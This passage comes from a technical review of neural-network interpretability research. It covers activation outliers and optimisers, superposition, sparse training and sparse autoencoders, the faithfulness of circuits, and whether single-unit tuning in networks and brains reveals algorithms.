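Another possible cause was the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Adding a very large number to a very small one loses digits, so a model might benefit from keeping large features in separate coordinates. But rotating the trained model changed its loss by less than retraining it from different random weights would. Elhage and colleagues then trained two models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers that read from and write to it. One model used the same rotation everywhere, and the other used a different one for each read and write.

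| Model | Kurtosis in the stream | Kurtosis of the activity entering the MLP blocks |
|---|---|---|
| No built-in rotation | Far above 3 | Far above 3 |
| One shared rotation | About 3 | Far above 3 |
| A different rotation each time | About 3 | Slightly above 3, mainly in early layers |

All three transformers learned equally well, so a transformer doesn't need the outliers. With a shared rotation, the outliers appeared along the axes in which the layers store their weights, not those of the stream. They nearly vanished when the rotations differed, which suggests that many layers have to share a set of axes for large outliers to build up. By elimination, Elhage and colleagues provisionally concluded that Adam, the optimiser, was the most likely remaining cause.

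### How an optimiser can prefer some axes

Plain gradient descent has no preferred axes. Let $W$ be a matrix that writes to the stream, $G$ the gradient of the loss with respect to $W$, and $\eta$ the step size. In a copy of the model with a rotated stream, the weights are $QW$ and the gradient is $QG$. One step gives

$$QW - \eta\,QG = Q(W - \eta G),$$

which is the rotated version of the original step. The two models therefore remain rotated copies of each other throughout training. If the distribution of starting weights also treats all directions alike, every rotation of the trained stream is equally likely.

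Adam instead divides each entry of the gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. On the first step, the result is approximately the entry's sign. For the gradient (3, 1), Adam moves along (1, 1). Rotating the gradient by 45 degrees gives (1.41, 2.83), and Adam again moves along (1, 1). Rotating this step back gives (1.41, 0), so the two models move in different directions. In symbols, $\text{sign}(QG)$ is generally not $Q\,\text{sign}(G)$.

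This shows that Adam can single out the coordinate axes, but not why it would produce huge values along them. He, Noci and colleagues, in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, derive an identity that explains part of it. Let $p_j$ be the total squared activity of unit $j$ over all inputs, and $c_{ij}$ the dot product of the activities of units $i$ and $j$. Then

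$$\|H^TH\|^2 = \sum_j p_j^2 + \sum_{i\neq j}c_{ij}^2.$$

The left side depends only on the similarity matrix, so rotation can't change it. Rotation can only shift the total between the first sum, which measures how concentrated the activity is, and the second, which measures how correlated the units are. In the earlier quantisation example, the vector (8, 0, 0, 0) gives 4,096 + 0, and its rotated version (4, 4, 4, 4) gives 1,024 + 3,072. The similarity matrix limits how large outliers can be, and the choice of axes determines how close they come to that limit. The limit rises if a layer represents different inputs as more alike.

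The identity also helps explain an odd result about normalisation. He and colleagues removed the normalisation layers, made other changes to keep training stable, and found that kurtosis fell by up to four orders of magnitude. But among the models that kept normalisation, the highest kurtosis came from a version with no gains, which treats every direction alike. Such a layer can't determine the axes, but it can affect how similar the inputs become, and so how much room there is for outliers.

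### Training without outliers

He and colleagues also found that optimisers that don't rescale each weight separately greatly reduce outliers without slowing learning. They used one of these, SOAP, to train a 125-million-parameter model with their architecture, which has no normalisation layers. Rounding the model to 8 bits raised its perplexity (a measure of error in predicting text) only from 14.71 to 14.87. The same rounding raised the perplexity of a standard model trained with Adam from 16.00 to 63.4.

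Muon is an optimiser of this kind that needs less computation. It replaces the gradient $G = USV^T$ with approximately $UV^T$, so it takes a step of the same size in every direction in which the gradient acts. In practice, it uses a running average of gradients in place of $G$. Rotating the gradient to $QG = (QU)SV^T$ changes the step to $QUV^T$, so Muon's step rotates with the gradient, whereas Adam's generally does not.

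However, changing the optimiser is not enough by itself. In *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained versions of a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens. The table gives the excess kurtosis of each version's activity, which is 0 for a Gaussian.

| Training | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Adam | 1,819 |
| Muon, with Adam for the token embeddings | 1,575 |
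| Muon, without Adam | 361 |
| Full recipe | 0.04 |

The full recipe still uses Adam for the embeddings, because Muon is slower there. It adds a trainable matrix after the embeddings to spread out any outliers, and replaces the separate gains in each normalisation layer with a single gain. Park and colleagues found that once outliers form anywhere, they tend to propagate through the network. The version without Adam still had many outliers, so Adam can't be the only cause. Separate gains aren't necessary for outliers either, because Elhage and colleagues saw outliers without them.

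Park and colleagues then trained a model with the full recipe on a trillion tokens, which took only 2% more computing time than Adam. After simple rounding to 4 bits, their model had a perplexity of 46, and the Adam model had 14,476. With *QuaRot*, which rotates the activity before rounding, their model reached 14.4 and the Adam model 16.6. GPTQ, which rounds the weights more carefully but doesn't rotate them, only brought the Adam model down to 3,723. Most of the damage to the Adam model therefore came from the axes along which its activity lay, and a rotation could repair it. However, *OffQ* (2026) still describes 4-bit models as unreliable, even with the best rotation methods.

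How common special axes will be in future residual streams depends partly on which optimiser engineers choose, and they choose it for other reasons. According to *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), developers have used Muon for models as large as the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, but most open models are still trained with Adam, and switching optimisers for fine-tuning (further training on a narrower task) gives worse results. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) compared Muon with AdamW, the usual form of Adam, in nearly 600 pretraining runs. Models pretrained with Muon on little data were better after fine-tuning than those pretrained with AdamW, but with enough pretraining data the AdamW models were better.

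Kurtosis shows that the axes differ from random directions, but it doesn't show whether any of the outlier coordinates tracks a meaningful variable.

### Activation functions without special axes

If elementwise activation functions create special axes, replacing them with rotation-symmetric ones should remove those axes. Bird (2025), in *Emergence of Quantised Representations Isolated to Anisotropic Functions*, tested this in small autoencoders. The ordinary version applied tanh to each unit. The symmetric version, one of the radial functions described earlier, applied it to the length of the whole activity vector and kept the direction:

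$$\sigma(z) = \tanh(\|z\|)\,\frac{z}{\|z\|}.$$

The functions agree along the axes, where both turn (1, 0) into (0.76, 0). They differ between the axes, where elementwise tanh turns (1, 1) into (0.76, 0.76) and the symmetric version turns it into (0.63, 0.63).

Bird trained five autoencoders of each kind to reconstruct small photographs and examined a layer of 18 units that came before any activation function. With elementwise tanh, the layer's activity gathered during training into narrow beams, mostly along the axes or diagonals between them, while with the symmetric function it stayed spread out. Deeper autoencoders with the symmetric function also formed some clusters, but not along the axes. Leaky ReLU and a symmetric version of it showed a similar contrast.

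Since no activation function acted before the layer, the functions after it must have shaped its activity through training. This is good evidence that elementwise functions can align activity with the axes, but it comes from density plots of small networks and doesn't show that the units became interpretable. A beam along a diagonal involves two units equally, and Bird didn't test whether the beams corresponded to variables in the photographs. Bird regards the beams as a distortion that the activation function imposes whatever the data, and preliminary results linked them to larger reconstruction errors. On that view, some of the order along a network's axes may reflect its activation function more than its task.

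### More features than units

Even in a layer with special axes, a unit may be *polysemantic*, meaning that it responds to several unrelated things. One possible reason is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units. A feature here is a property of the input that the network represents as a direction in its activity. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studies this with an autoencoder that compresses a list of features $x$ into $h = Wx$ and reconstructs them as $\text{ReLU}(W^Th + b)$.

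The smallest case has two features and one hidden unit. Let each feature be 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, independently of the other. With $W = (1, -1)$ and $b = 0$, the unit's activity is $x_1 - x_2$.

| Features | Hidden unit | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 |
| 0, 1 | −1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 |

The ReLU removes the negative value that each feature causes in the other's output, so the reconstruction fails only when both features are present. The average squared error is $2p^2$. If the unit stored just the first feature, the best constant guess for the second would be $p$, with an error of $p(1-p)$. A polysemantic unit that stores both features therefore gives a lower error when the features are rare enough, with $p < 1/3$. For features that are present 10% of the time, the error is 0.02 if they share the unit and 0.09 if they don't.

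The hidden layer in this model is linear, so with two or more hidden units it can rotate freely, and the features' overlap has nothing to do with the axes. But nonnegative units with fixed axes can share features too. Take four ReLU units and six features, and let each feature activate a different pair of units at strength 1. The next layer can detect the feature that uses units $i$ and $j$ with

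$$\text{ReLU}(h_i + h_j - 1).$$

Every unit responds to three features, but if only one feature is present, its detector outputs 1 and the others output 0. The code makes errors only when features occur together. For example, if one feature activates units 1 and 2 and another activates units 3 and 4, all six detectors respond. The theorems that predict modular units don't rule out this code, because they assume the layer has enough units for all the variables.

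*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) describes a similar arrangement in the MLP units of a language model. Some units responded to "social security" but also to many unrelated phrases. The summed activity of three such units separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other phrase examined. Someone who recorded only one of these units would have had trouble identifying its role in representing the phrase.

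### Mixed units without a shortage

Polysemantic units can also appear when a layer has plenty of room. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues trace some of them to the random starting weights. Suppose a network has at least as many units as features, and a penalty favours sparse activity. Each feature tends to end up in the unit that happened to represent it most strongly at the start. With $n$ features and $m$ units, any two features have a chance of $1/m$ of starting out strongest in the same unit, so the expected number of such pairs is

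$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2m}.$$

With 256 features and 4,096 units, about 8 pairs of features share a unit, even though each feature could have its own with 3,840 units left over. In about half of these pairs, the two features have weights of opposite sign, as in the one-unit example above. If the two features never occur together, the ReLU prevents any error, so training can't reduce the error by separating them.

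Here a sparsity penalty breaks rotation symmetry but still leaves some units mixed. Noise in the units' activity can have the same effect. But the argument depends on how often the two features occur together. If they often did, sharing a unit would cause errors that training could reduce by moving one of them.

A polysemantic unit therefore does not prove superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, also requires evidence that the features' directions are not at right angles and that a specified decoder can recover the features. To show that a layer holds more features than units, one has to count the features that can be recovered.

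Some units look polysemantic only because of how investigators label the inputs. In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) point out that a neuron active for both the "lender" and "riverside" meanings of "bank" may be responding to the word itself. In language models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters, they found that neurons' responses overlapped consistently more for the same word with different meanings than for different words with the same meaning. A neuron that responds to a word's form depends on one variable, but it looks mixed when its inputs are labelled by meaning.

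## Can constraints be imposed to make artificial networks readable?

Engineers who want readable units can train a network under constraints that favour them, or fit a constrained code to the activity of a network that is already trained. Training under constraints usually reduces performance somewhat. Fitting a code afterwards doesn't change the network, but the network may not compute with the units that the code provides.

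### Making units compete

An early attempt changed only the activation function. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, replaced the GELU in the MLP blocks of language models with

$$\text{SoLU}(z)_i = z_i\,\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The fraction is largest for the unit with the largest sum, so strong units suppress weak ones. The vectors (4, 0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2, 2) both have length 4. SoLU leaves the first almost intact, at (3.79, 0, 0, 0), but shrinks the second to (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has length 1. A feature therefore loses strength if it spreads over many units.

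On its own, this change made models perform only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Adding a LayerNorm after the SoLU removed this loss in performance. LayerNorm rescales its input, so it can amplify a feature that SoLU has suppressed. It also cancels SoLU's denominator, so the network behaves exactly as if each unit had the activation function $z\,e^z$ and did not compete with the others. Elhage and colleagues suspect that this lets superposition back in through small activities, which may be why performance recovered.

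Human evaluators spent a minute or two on each unit, looking for a single rule that explained at least 80% of its strongest responses. In models with up to 40 layers, they found one for about 60% of SoLU units and 35% of ordinary units. With 64 layers, the figures were 42% and 33%. The researchers later lost confidence in this measure because, like the top images in the study by Szegedy and colleagues, it gives little information about a unit's weaker responses.

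Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, used a stricter rule. Each MLP block in their five-layer model has 8,192 ReLU units, but only the eight most active stay on for each token. A unit's score is how accurately a language model can guess which held-out passages activate it, using a description the language model wrote from the unit's strongest responses. The guesses were 86.6% accurate, compared with 60.5% for an ordinary model with the same loss, 66.7% for one with the same width, and 50% for random guessing.

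According to a formula fitted to 35 models, cutting the number of active units from 64 to 8 requires a layer about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss. All of the models were small and trained on simple children's stories, so this ratio may not hold for larger ones.

### Removing most of the connections

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, constrained the connections instead. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero. They gradually tightened this limit until about one weight in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. They also limited activity, only mildly, by allowing a quarter of the values at each point to be nonzero.

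A penalty on the number of nonzero weights, unlike one on squared weights, breaks the rotation symmetry of the residual stream, because after a rotation, a unit that had read a single coordinate would generally need connections to several.

A limit on the number of connections is not always enough to determine which variables the hidden units represent, though. Suppose a linear network receives size and brightness and must output their sum and difference. If its hidden units represent size and brightness, it needs two incoming weights and four outgoing ones, for a total of six connections. If they represent the sum and difference, it needs four incoming and two outgoing, which is also six.

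Gao and colleagues trained their models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the matching quotation mark. For each task they looked for the smallest *circuit*, a set of units and connections that can do the task while everything else is frozen at its average activity. Circuits in a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss.

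The quotation-mark circuit has just nine connections. One MLP unit detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head then carries the second unit's signal to the end of the string.

Another circuit measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues realised that a long list should dilute this average, and the complete model did fail on long nested lists, as did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence for their explanation than the circuit's size, because the explanation predicted a mistake that they hadn't used to find the circuit.

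Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable ability. Widening a model without adding nonzero weights improves both its performance and its readability, but the method has not preserved readability beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, still lists this as an obstacle. Even in the small models, units in the more complex circuits often take part in several tasks.

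Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether the surviving weights can be explained individually. They set a weight to zero, found the tokens whose predictions changed most, and had a language model write a rule describing those tokens. To test the rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, and separately only where it did not. A good rule had to result in at least 75% of the lost performance being recovered in the first case and at most 25% in the second.

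On new text, 15% of the nonzero weights in the model from Gao and colleagues reliably had such a rule, as did 9.6% in a second sparse model. The figures for two dense models were 1.5% and 0.4%. Sparse training helps, but most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no short explanation of this kind.

### When a small circuit misleads

The circuits themselves may not reflect how the model computes. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, then tested the search procedure on a nonsense task: continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The procedure found a circuit of about 30 nodes (units or channels) that did this with over 95% accuracy, though the model had no reason to have learned it. Choosing the correct pronoun, a real task, took about 10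 nodes.

In another test, a sentence named two people and the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first. The search used only sentences in which the two people had different genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person. Many of the 77 successful searches produced circuits that used this shortcut. These circuits almost always chose the wrong pronoun when both people had the same gender, whereas the complete model gave the right one an average probability of 0.81.

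Some nodes also responded to different things in the circuit and in the complete model. The final normalisation step can help a small circuit score well, because removing most of the network shrinks the activity that reaches this step, which then amplifies the remaining signal. When Drori fixed the scaling at its value in the complete model, the circuits had to be much larger to perform equally well. Drori also set removed activity to zero instead of its average, which may have made the circuits less faithful to the complete model. The results count against the search procedure rather than sparse training, but the small circuits were the main evidence that sparse training makes models readable.

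### Rounding each unit

Latent quantisation, the rounding method Dorrell and colleagues used for their image autoencoder, limits the values a unit can take. In *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization*, Hsu, Dorrell and colleagues (2023) gave each hidden unit its own list of ten learned values and rounded its activity to the nearest one. They also used unusually strong weight decay.

Rounding breaks rotation symmetry because rotation can change how many values each unit needs. If two variables each take the values −1, 0 and 1, two units aligned with them need three values each to represent all nine combinations. After a 45-degree rotation, one unit's activity is proportional to the sum of the variables and the other's to their difference. Both the sum and the difference can be −2, −1, 0, 1 or 2, so each unit needs five values.

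Even with rounding, a flexible decoder could use a scrambled code that assigns the nine combinations to the nine pairs of values in any order. Weight decay favours codes that are simple to decode, and Hsu and colleagues conjecture that the simplest code is close to the way the data arose.

Across four sets of images, the method's average modularity score was 0.76, compared with 0.40 for an ordinary autoencoder and 0.54 for one trained with the nonnegativity and energy constraints of Whittington and colleagues. Without weight decay, the score fell to 0.63. The reconstructions remained good. However, the variables behind these images take a limited number of distinct values, as the rounded units do, and Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may suit such benchmarks too well. They also say they do not fully understand why it works.

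### A sparse autoencoder, symmetry by symmetry

Retraining a large language model under such constraints is usually too expensive, so researchers more often fit a *sparse autoencoder* to a finished one. It takes an activity vector $h$ from one layer and encodes it as a longer list $z$, most of whose entries are zero:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_eh + b_e), \qquad \hat h = Dz + b_d.$$

The entries of $z$ are called *latents*. Each column $d_i$ of the *dictionary* $D$ is the direction that latent $i$ adds to the reconstruction $\hat h$. Training minimises

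$$\|h-\hat h\|^2 + \alpha\sum_i z_i.$$

Another version, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest latents for each input.

Without constraints on $z$, any invertible matrix could mix the latents, as in the hidden layer of a linear network.

*Rotation.* Suppose two features never occur together and each has its own latent. Rotating the code by 45 degrees would spread each feature over both latents. This would raise an L1 penalty, as shown earlier, and make one entry negative, which a ReLU cannot output. A TopK rule with $k = 1$ would delete one of the two entries. This argument applies only to features that are usually absent. Whittington and colleagues trained linear networks on variables that were nearly always present, and a sparsity penalty alone left the units mixed.

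*Scale.* If the directions can have any length, training could shrink the penalty towards zero without making the code any sparser. For example, increasing the length of a latent's direction from 1 to 100 while reducing its activity from 4 to 0.04 leaves its contribution unchanged but makes its penalty 100 times smaller. The usual remedy is to fix the length of every $d_i$ at 1.

Even then, the penalty distorts the code. If a feature has strength $x$ and its direction is at right angles to the others, the best activity $z$ minimises $(x-z)^2 + \alpha z$. For features stronger than $\alpha/2$, this gives $z = x - \alpha/2$, so every active latent is too weak by $\alpha/2$.

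TopK avoids this and also removes most of the scale symmetry by itself. With $k = 1$ and activities (3, 2), TopK keeps the first latent. Doubling the second activity gives (3, 4), so TopK keeps the second latent instead. Only scaling all the latents by a common factor is still possible, and the fixed length rules that out too.

None of these constraints fixes the order of the latents, so latents 17 and 18 could be swapped. *Matryoshka* autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls, partly fix the order by requiring the first group of latents to reconstruct the activity by itself, the first two groups to reconstruct it together, and so on. The most useful general features therefore tend to come first, but latents within a group can still be swapped, like neurons of the same type.

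### Do the same latents come back?

Results differ on whether two runs on the same data find the same latents in a different order, as one might expect with rotation and scale removed. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust to the random seed. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found much less agreement between larger TopK autoencoders trained on identical data with only the starting weights changed.

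The latents of two autoencoders were matched one to one, once by their incoming weights and once by their dictionary directions. A latent counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. (The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) With 32,768 latents on a 160-million-parameter model, 42% were shared, but with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, only 30% were.

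A cosine threshold of 0.7 is lenient, since it allows an angle of about 46 degrees. Many of the unshared latents had clear explanations, so a single run misses interpretable features that another would find. Autoencoders with a sparsity penalty shared more latents across runs than TopK autoencoders.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give a more hopeful account in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 and calculated how often each latent in one autoencoder reappeared in the others, using the same threshold but comparing only dictionary directions. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of them and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%.

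| Type of autoencoder | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with sparsity penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK with nested sparsity levels | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU (a learned threshold for each latent) | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The most reproducible type gave the worst reconstruction. Training for longer reduced the share of unstable TopK latents until it levelled off at about 8%.

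Removing the unstable latents harmed the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. The individual unstable latents changed from run to run, but together they occupied much the same subspace each time.

Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this pattern with artificial data containing 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The 80 features outside the plane reappeared in almost every run, but the 20 in it reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The autoencoders found the plane but divided it differently in each run, so some of the freedom to mix features had returned within the plane.

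### When is a sparse code unique?

The plane causes trouble because codes that use its features may not be unique. Suppose we know the dictionary, and every activity vector is a combination of at most $k$ of its directions. If two codes gave the same vector, their difference would be a combination of at most $2k$ directions that equals zero. The code is therefore unique if every set of $2k$ directions is linearly independent. Any three directions in a plane are dependent, so the 20 features in the plane violate this condition.

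Finding the dictionary also requires suitable data. If only one feature is present at a time, the activity vectors lie along separate rays from the origin, which form the dictionary. If features occur in pairs, the vectors fill parts of planes. A feature that occurs with two different partners lies where its two planes intersect, but one that always occurs with the same partner has only one plane, and sparsity doesn't determine its direction within that plane.

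These arguments assume that the code is exact and that the right $k$ is known, neither of which is guaranteed for real autoencoders. Training may also stop at a local optimum, which is how Paulo and Belrose explain the disagreement between seeds. *Convex Efficient Coding* shows that a modified form of nonnegative sparse coding is convex in the similarity matrix, which would rule out bad local optima. But the result requires at least as many latents as inputs, so it does not cover Paulo and Belrose's autoencoders, which had 32,768 latents and were trained on 8 billion tokens.

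### Split and absorbed features

A unique code could still divide the features unhelpfully. As a dictionary grows, one general latent often splits into several specific ones, so the dictionary size the researcher chooses affects which features appear.

A related problem is *absorption*, in which a specific latent replaces a general one on some inputs. Suppose a language model represents "starts with L" and "lion" as two directions at right angles, each with strength 1. The word "lion" contains both features, so a faithful code activates two latents and has a sparsity penalty of 2. The dictionary could instead contain a "lion" latent that points halfway between the two directions. This latent alone, with activity 1.41, reconstructs the word exactly, and the penalty falls to 1.41.

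After absorption, the "starts with L" latent responds to "lamp" and "letter" but not to "lion". Anyone who trusted its label would wrongly conclude that the model did not represent the first letter of "lion". Absorption can improve sparsity in every training run, so it can produce latents that are perfectly reproducible and still misleading. It resembles the mixing that Dorrell and colleagues predict when some combinations never occur, since no word can be "lion" without starting with L.

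### Does the network use these units?

The model built by Korznikov and colleagues allows a direct test because the output of each MLP block is a sum of eight known directions. They trained a sparse autoencoder on one block's output with the correct number of latents and the correct $k$. Its reconstruction error was under 4%, but the average cosine between a true direction and the closest learned one was only 0.465. The closest of 8,192 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.24.

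A *transcoder* did better, with an average of 0.709. It has the same structure but predicts a block's output from the block's input, so it has to imitate the computation as well as its result. Transcoders can still misrepresent the computation, however. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* reports that, in a toy model whose true circuit is known, a transcoder spanning several layers could replace a multi-step calculation with a sum of one-step calculations that gave the same answers.

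To link an ordinary model more closely to a readable one, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with *bridges* that translate activity between them at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's channel for quotation mark type and carried the change through the bridges to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar change in a second task had a weaker effect. These results are promising but cover only two hand-picked channels in small models.

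The original units may also be worth examining first. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues report that MLP units describe a language model as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, and they use these units to trace circuits directly.

Someone who plans to rely on imposed units can check several things:

1. **Other seeds.** Train the code several times and report how many units recur, together with the rule for counting a match.
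2. **An untrained network.** Gerasimov and colleagues found that latents from a randomly initialised GPT-2 could still get high scores for their explanations, although few of them were stable.
3. **Weak responses and silences.** Test a label on inputs that activate the unit slightly, and on inputs where the label says it should respond but it doesn't. The second test can reveal absorption.
4. **The complete network.** Change the unit while everything else is running and see whether the output changes as the label predicts. For a circuit, a commenter on Drori's post recommends removing random or deliberately troublesome subsets of the other units, because removing all of them at once can let errors cancel.
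5. **New situations.** Use the explanation to predict a failure, as with the long nested lists, and run the same method on a nonsense task to see how easily it produces a convincing story.
6. **The price.** Compare the constrained network with an ordinary one that used the same amount of computation. For a fitted code, put the reconstruction back into the network and measure how much worse its predictions become.

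## Can the algorithm be inferred from single-unit responses?

Once a network has readable units, an investigator still has to get from their tuning curves to the steps by which the network solves its task. Whittington and Dorrell argue that this is often possible. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The task, the architecture and a few physical limits leave only some algorithms that work well.
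2. The same limits remove most of the freedom in how units carry out an algorithm, so the algorithm largely determines the tuning curves.
3. Tuning curves can therefore reveal which algorithm a network uses.

Inferring the algorithm from tuning curves also requires that rival algorithms produce different tuning curves. Similarly, a fever is weak evidence for a particular illness, even one that always causes fever, because many other illnesses cause it too.

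### The twisted XOR task

Whittington and Dorrell's main example is a variant of the XOR task. The first two inputs are each −1 or 1, and the network must output 1 if they match and −1 if they don't. A third input is Δ when they match and −Δ when they don't, so it also gives the answer. A network can use the third input alone, which takes two ReLU units, or give each of the four input combinations its own unit. The table shows the hidden activity for each solution at a value of Δ that favours it.

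| Input | Target | Two units, Δ = 1 | Four units, Δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, Δ) | 1 | 1, 0 | 1.22, 0, 0, 0 |
| (−1, −1, Δ) | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1.22, 0, 0 |
| (1, −1, −Δ) | −1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1.22, 0 |
| (−1, 1, −Δ) | −1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1.22 |

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) introduced the task in *Make Haste Slowly* and explained the choice of solution by learning speed. They trained networks of 128 ReLU units from very small weights. Early in training, a group of units that respond to the same points grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to the correlation $s$ between its inputs and the targets. For the two-unit solution $s = \Delta/2$, and for the four-unit solution $s = \sqrt{2+\Delta^2}/4$. The solution that grows faster removes the error first, leaving none to drive the other's growth. The two rates are equal at $\Delta = \sqrt{2/3} \approx 0.82$, and the trained networks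 behaved like the faster solution on either side of this value. Below it, they used the XOR structure even though the third input alone would have separated the classes.

Whittington and Dorrell get the same threshold from energy. Suppose a unit's activity is $r$ times the size $\alpha$ of its incoming weights, and its outgoing weight is $\beta$. An output of size 1 requires $r\alpha\beta = 1$, so the unit's squared weights add up to at least $2/r$. With two units, $r = \Delta$ and the minimum total is $4/\Delta$. With four, $r = \sqrt{2+\Delta^2}$ and the minimum total is $8/\sqrt{2+\Delta^2}$.

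| Δ | Learning rate $s$, two units | Learning rate $s$, four units | Weight cost, two units | Weight cost, four units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 8 | 5.33 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.433 | 4 | 4.62 |

The agreement arises because the cost equals $2/s$ for both solutions, so here the solution that is faster to learn always has the lower cost. An investigator who finds one unit per point can therefore tell which algorithm the network uses, but not whether an energy budget or the course of training selected it.

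The solution with the smaller penalty also has the smallest penalty possible for ReLU units without biases. In a network with no error, the products of output and target sum to 4 over all the points. A unit with incoming weights of size $|w|$ and outgoing weight $a$ can contribute at most $2\Delta|a||w|$ to this sum if it responds to both points of a class, and at most $\sqrt{2+\Delta^2}\,|a||w|$ if it responds to only one. Each unit's penalty is at least $2|a||w|$, so the network's total penalty is at least 8 divided by the larger of $2\Delta$ and $\sqrt{2+\Delta^2}$, which is exactly the smaller of the two solutions' penalties. Away from the threshold, only units with the tuning in the first table reach this bound, so the missing premise holds and the inference from tuning to algorithm is sound.

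But the example doesn't show that looking at single units is necessary. In the two-unit solution, the two points of each class have identical activity patterns, while in the four-unit solution, every pair of patterns has a dot product of zero. The similarity matrix therefore distinguishes the two algorithms just as well, and would still do so after any rotation.

The algorithm is harder to infer from tuning alone in another task from Jarvis and colleagues. A network received an object and one of three contexts, and had to report the object's properties, some of which applied in every context and others in only one. Some hidden units became active in all three contexts, and the rest formed three groups, each active in two, so no unit was specific to one context. With four or five contexts, each of these groups was active in all but one. This mixed arrangement was the fastest to learn.

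Each group of units drives the outputs for the contexts in which it is active, but it also drives outputs that belong to other contexts, and the remaining groups cancel these errors. Judged by its responses alone, a unit that is active in contexts 1 and 2 appears to supply only the properties that those contexts call for. The tuning curves were reliable and orderly, but Jarvis and colleagues needed a theory of the whole network to find out what the units were doing.

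### Grid cells and place cells

Whittington and Dorrell also give an example from neuroscience. Grid cells and place cells look very similar when a rodent explores an arena and the population's activity is plotted along its top principal directions. The individual cells are obviously different, which led theorists to propose different circuits and purposes for them: memory for place cells, and a spatial framework that carries over to new places for grid cells. Whittington and Dorrell admit that the comparison is "slightly a straw man", because other population analyses would separate the two.

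Studies of whole populations support this. In *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022) treated the activity of one grid module at each moment as a point, and asked what shape the points form. They grew a ball around every point and recorded which holes persisted as the balls expanded. A torus, the surface of a doughnut, is one connected piece with two independent loops and one cavity. All six modules they recorded in rats had this signature when the rats were in an open arena.

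The torus persisted on a wheel-shaped track that distorted the lattices of individual cells. It also persisted in five of the six modules during REM sleep, when the animal isn't moving. This persistence favours *attractor* models, in which connections among the grid cells restrict them to a fixed set of joint patterns, over models in which each cell inherits its lattice from its inputs. Single-cell maps are less useful for studying the circuit. In the simulations of *Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor*, attractors of different shapes produced grid cells with similar spacing and regularity.

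The results for place cells are different. *Calcium Imaging Reveals Fast Tuning Dynamics of Hippocampal Place Cells* reduced the activity of more than 200 cells per mouse to two dimensions, using a nonlinear method that had no information about the animal's position. This produced a map of the mouse's surroundings, which projecting onto the principal directions failed to recover. The right population analysis could therefore have distinguished the two kinds of cell.

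The population analysis may have needed single-cell responses to get started, though. Gardner and colleagues first sorted their cells into modules by comparing firing maps, and excluded cells that were also tuned to head direction. Hermansen, Klindt and Dunn (2024), in *Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior*, didn't use firing maps and instead grouped cells whose activity rose and fell together. They found tori even in mice running on a wheel, but no recognisable shape when they analysed 483 grid cells without grouping them.

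Cells can be grouped in this way without tuning curves, but only if the population has special axes. A random rotation of the whole population would mix a little of every module into every unit, leaving no groups to find. *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology* (di Sarra, Jha and Roudi, 2025) reports that neural oscillations play a key role in making the torus appear, so the torus may not reflect the attractor alone.

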